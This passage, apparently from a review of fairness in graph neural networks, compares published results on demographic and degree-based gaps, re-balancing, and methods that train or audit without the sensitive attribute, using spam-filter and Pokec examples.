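| NBA, nationality | 73% | 63.6% | 71.2% | 6.0 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 17.8 |

The edges raised accuracy and widened every gap, although the change in ΔSP for NBA players is about as large as the variation between runs. Some of the increase in ΔSP may be harmless, because a more accurate model will reflect real regional differences in where people work. These differences don't explain the rise in ΔEO, which compares only people in the positive class.

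Dai and Wang also measured how easily a model can predict users' region on Pokec-z. A GCN trained on the 200 users whose region was known predicted the region of others with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a neural network that did not use the edges.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Data*, offer a more direct test of deletion. They trained their method, FairGKD, once with the sensitive attribute among the features and once without it. The table gives ΔSP for a GCN and for GIN, a GNN that adds up its neighbours' representations:

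| Graph and attribute | GCN: kept | GCN: deleted | GIN: kept | GIN: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, region | 4.16 | 7.72 | 1.60 | 4.78 |
| Pokec-n, region | 0.87 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 2.10 |
| Recidivism, race | 7.12 | 5.98 | 8.37 | 5.89 |

Deleting the region attribute widened the gap on Pokec-z by more than three points with both GNNs, while deleting race narrowed the gap on Recidivism. Zhu and colleagues suggest that features correlated with region still reveal it. An organisation should therefore measure the effect of deleting an attribute before relying on deletion as a safeguard.

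Besides the edge filtering described earlier, the method of Lu and colleagues adds a training penalty on the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. Lu and colleagues tested the parts separately, which makes it possible to see what each contributes to ΔSP:

| Graph and attribute | Plain GCN | Filtering only | Penalty only | Penalty, random edges filtered | Full method |
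|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, nationality | 9.50 | 6.54 | 9.20 | 7.43 | 2.29 |
| German, gender | 6.45 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 2.12 | 3.12 |
| Credit, age | 3.45 | 8.91 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Income, race | 14.68 | 21.84 | 2.88 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Pokec-n, region | 1.56 | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

Filtering alone left a 22-point gap on Income, a graph of 14,821 people from US census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000. The penalty alone matched or beat the full method on German, Credit and Income. Filtering random edges worked about as well as filtering the suspect ones on every dataset except NBA. The NBA test set has only about 100 players, so that result is weak evidence that most of the bias comes from hubs and triangles. The edges in Income and Credit join people with similar features, so the features probably already contain much of the group information.

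The size of the gap also depends heavily on the experiment. For a plain GCN on Pokec-n, ΔSP between regions is 9.6 points in Dai and Wang's results, 2.8 in *Grad2Fair* and 1.6 in both Lu's and Zhu's results. Dai and Wang trained on 500 labelled users, while Lu and colleagues trained on half of all users and may have defined the classes differently. A published gap is therefore a poor guide to what another team will find on the same graph.

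### When network position depends on group

Degree affects people's opportunities more directly in link prediction, where a platform recommends new friends. A common way to score a possible friendship is to multiply the two users' representations entry by entry and add up the results. Symmetric scaling gives high-degree users larger representations, so a user with 25 friends gets about five times the score of a user with one, other things being equal. The user with 25 friends is therefore recommended more often and gains more friends.

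If 90% of users in region A and 60% in region B have one friend (a multiplier of 1), and the rest have 25 (a multiplier of 5), the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 in A and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 in B. *Networked Inequality* (Subramonian, Sagun and Sun, 2023) studies this tendency to favor high-degree users, called preferential attachment. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (Marey, Perez and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the point that differences in degree lead to unequal chances of forming new links across groups.

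Marey and colleagues tested how much a network's structure determines such disparities. They generated 1,024 artificial networks for each of three settings, modelled on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship. They varied the relative size of two groups and how strongly people preferred their own group, then had each model recommend ten new connections per person. In link prediction, the parity measure compares recommendations within a group with recommendations between groups.

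A second model, using only measurements of the network, could predict how unfair the recommendations would be, explaining more than 90% of the variation in unfairness between networks. Homophily alone gave 81% to 97% of that explanatory power.

To test whether anything besides homophily mattered, Marey and colleagues ran six fairness-aware methods on 256 networks per setting. They ranked the networks on every measure, removed the part of each ranking that homophily could explain, and correlated what was left. Parity still tended to be worse in networks where the groups' degree distributions differed more, so that one group held more of the hubs, and in networks with more unequal neighbourhoods or flows of information. For equal opportunity, the direction of the relationship depended on the method and the setting.

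Marey and colleagues held homophily constant only statistically, and did not generate networks with identical homophily and different hubs. The networks were also artificial and the task was link prediction, so the result is only suggestive for a spam filter. Still, it gives a platform a reason to compare degree distributions between regions, as well as count the friendships that cross between them.

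Good group averages can also hide gaps between members of the same group in different parts of the network. *k-hop Fairness* (Marey, Viard and Laclau, 2026) describes a network with one mixed cluster and one cluster where everybody belongs to the same group. A model that must recommend more friendships between groups can most easily do so in the mixed cluster, where such friendships are already likely. The parity measure then improves, but people in the segregated cluster gain nothing. The paper proposes measuring fairness separately for people two steps apart, three steps apart and so on.

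### Balancing groups within each class

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, argue that much unfairness comes from something simpler than the edges. Some combinations of class and group have few labelled nodes, so they contribute little to training. Ordinary class weights don't fix this, as an invented set of 1,000 labelled accounts shows:

| Labelled accounts | Number | Total weight with class weights | Total weight with group weights |
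|---|---|---|---|
| North, spam | 20 | 100 | 250 |
| North, genuine | 480 | 267 | 250 |
| South, spam | 80 | 400 | 250 |
| South, genuine | 420 | 233 | 250 |

Class weights give spam and genuine accounts a total weight of 500 each. In the south, spam goes from 16% of accounts to 63% of the weight, and in the north from 4% to 27%. The difference between the regions therefore grows from 12 percentage points to 36, which strengthens the incentive for a model that can infer region from friendships to label southern accounts as spam. Group weights, which treat each of the four combinations of region and class as its own class, remove this association between region and spam.

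Li and colleagues tried group weights and over-sampling, which duplicates examples from the small combinations, on the German, Recidivism and Credit graphs. Both methods matched or beat specialised fair GNNs on the trade-off between F1 and ΔSP. The edges in all three graphs join similar people, so the finding may not apply to friendship graphs. Li and colleagues also warn that heavy weights on a few examples can cause overfitting and more false alarms among the larger groups.

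FairGB creates blended nodes instead of duplicates. It mixes a training node with one that has the same class but a different group, or the same group but a different class, and blends their neighbours in the same proportions. For example, it might mix a spammer from the south with a spammer from the north or with a genuine user from the south. It then weights each combination of class and group by the inverse of its contribution to the gradient, because equal numbers of nodes don't guarantee equal influence on training.

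Group weights require the region of every labelled account. If southern accounts really are spam four times as often, choosing equal weights deliberately removes that difference from training. This is easy to defend when region should play no part in the decision, but the predicted probabilities will no longer match the real rates.

### Training without the attribute

Many organisations cannot follow this advice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, give the example of American creditors, who must lend fairly under Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rules without asking applicants their race, religion, nationality or sex. Several methods therefore try to narrow demographic gaps without using the sensitive attribute.

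FairGKD, from Zhu and colleagues, relies on the observation that a model trained on features alone, or on edges alone, tends to have smaller gaps but lower accuracy than one trained on both. It trains a features-only model and an edges-only model and combines their representations. A GNN trained on the full data then learns to imitate the combined representations while also learning from the labels. But Zhu and colleagues train the combining step to reproduce the representations of an ordinary GNN, so it may restore some of the bias that the separate models avoided.

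FairGKD's results are modest. Zhu and colleagues' main results come from a version that keeps the sensitive attribute among the features. Without the attribute, FairGKD had a larger gap on both Pokec graphs than a plain GCN that kept it. FairGKD also did little to reduce the largest gap in the data, which was between users on either side of age 25 and would have been missed by an audit of region alone. The plain GCN's ΔSP for this age split was 57 points on Pokec-z and 62 on Pokec-n, and FairGKD reduced these only to 55 and 59.

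*fairGNN-WOD* instead guesses the missing attribute. Its first stage fits a model of how a hidden binary attribute could have produced the observed features and edges. A penalty keeps the guess from depending on the class, since otherwise the method might put everyone who was refused a loan in the same group. The second stage splits each node's representation into several parts and finds the one that best predicts the guessed attribute. It then masks that part and penalises any remaining covariance between the guessed attribute and the class prediction. On Credit, ΔSP fell from 11.7 points with a plain GCN to 3.6, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 8.4 to 2.8 with no loss of AUC.

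Nothing in the first stage ties the hidden attribute to region. Given the same data, it could just as well find age, or a split between well-connected and isolated users. The paper raises this objection to an earlier method that finds groups from the network, but the objection applies here too, and the paper doesn't report how often its own guesses were right.

*Grad2Fair* avoids guessing. It trains a first model on the examples that the model is already most confident about, which exaggerates any shortcuts it has learned. It then takes the training nodes that this model gets wrong and calculates how sharply the loss on each would change with the node's features. Scaled to between 0 and 1, this sensitivity $\tilde k_u$ sets the node's weight in training the final model:

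$$w_u = 1+\lambda\,\tilde k_u$$

With $\lambda=10$, the most sensitive misclassified node counts 11 times as much as a correctly classified one.

The idea is based on a correlation of 0.93 between ΔSP and the difference in two groups' average gradients on misclassified nodes, measured across seven artificial graphs. The two groups' gradients hardly overlapped in the German dataset but overlapped completely in Pokec-z, so an ordinary model's gradients carry little information about region there.

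With a GCN, Grad2Fair reduced ΔSP on Credit from 11.9 points to 4.7, while FairGKD only reached 11.8. But Grad2Fair's standard deviation over five runs was 4.6 points, so some runs probably closed almost the whole gap and others very little of it. Accuracy and F1 also rose, as would happen if some runs had moved towards predicting "no default" for nearly everyone.

The Credit and Pokec-n results leave out the method's first stage. On Credit, ablation tests had shown that the method was fairer and more accurate without it. An organisation without the sensitive attribute could not have made that choice, because it depended on knowing the true gap.

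### What can be certified without the attribute

*Grad2Fair* also proposes GradDist, a measure of bias that needs no sensitive attribute. It is the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of the misclassified nodes' gradients, divided by the full range. For example, peaks at 0.2 and 0.5 in a range from 0 to 0.8 give 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. On three families of artificial graphs, GradDist had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias built into them. In a real graph, two peaks could come from two kinds of spam or two levels of degree just as easily as from two groups of people. A high score is a reason to investigate, but a model may still be unfair if its score is low.

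A guessed attribute can be used to measure a gap between groups, within limits. Suppose a northern and a southern region have the same number of users, and the guess is right for 80% of users in each. The group guessed as northern is then 80% northern and 20% southern, and the reverse holds for the other group. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the model's predictions, the measured gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the real one, so a 10-point gap looks like 6 points, and a measured gap of zero implies a real gap of zero.

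Dai and Wang prove a more general version of this. Their method, FairGNN, trains against guessed regions, and on Pokec-z it reduced ΔSP from 9.9 to 0.9 with almost no loss of accuracy. They argue that mistakes in the guesses are independent of the classifier's representations because the network that guesses regions shares no weights with the classifier. But both networks use the same friendships, so a northerner with mostly southern friends is likely to get both the wrong region and a typically southern prediction. This would make the measured gap larger than it should be.

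The published results for all of these methods come from tests against the true attributes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, point out that an organisation can request the attributes for testing even if it can't use them in training. Where the law allows this, a survey of volunteers may be enough. If the model flags about half of the users, the standard error of ΔSP is 3.5 percentage points with 400 volunteers from each region and one point with 5,000 from each. Isolated users may be less likely to answer, so the auditor should weight the answers to match the degree distribution of all users.

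### Whether closing a structural gap closes a demographic one

No experiment described so far reduces a degree gap or a class gap and then measures a demographic gap on the same graph. *GCARe* covers both kinds of group, but on different graphs. The closest evidence is from Lu and colleagues, who trained with balanced class weights and, without the parity penalty, still found demographic gaps of 22 points on Income and 9 on Credit. They did not publish results without the class weights, so the weights' effect on these gaps is unknown.

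The earlier example of rare classes among low-degree nodes shows why the answer could go either way. There, equal class weights caught more spammers but wrongly flagged more genuine users, and both effects were largest among users with one friend. Suppose that the same rates apply, and that 90% of users in region A and 60% in region B have one friend, while the rest have four:

| Measure | Region A, before | Region B, before | Gap | Region A, after | Region B, after | Gap |
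|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers caught | 48.8% | 63.2% | 14.4 | 85.4% | 89.6% | 4.2 |
| Genuine users wrongly flagged | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 10.5% | 4.1 |

After the repair, the filter wrongly flags 41 more of every 1,000 genuine users in region A than in region B, up from three more before. But if spam is the positive class, ΔEO falls by 10 points, which makes the repair look like a success for both regions.

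A degree repair is safer in this example because it would reduce both kinds of error, but current repairs have little effect. GraphPatcher raised accuracy on low-degree nodes by an average of two percentage points. If the share of low-degree users differed by 30 points between two regions, and accuracy for high-degree users did not change, this gain would narrow the accuracy gap between the regions by 0.6 points. Even a survey of 5,000 people per region would be too small to detect that change.

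The missing experiment would not be hard to run. The Pokec extracts contain real friendships and each user's region, gender and age. A researcher could compare accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO for every combination of region and degree group before and after applying one of the degree repairs. The split into two parts would show whether any improvement came from narrowing the degree gap or from better predictions for one region at every degree.
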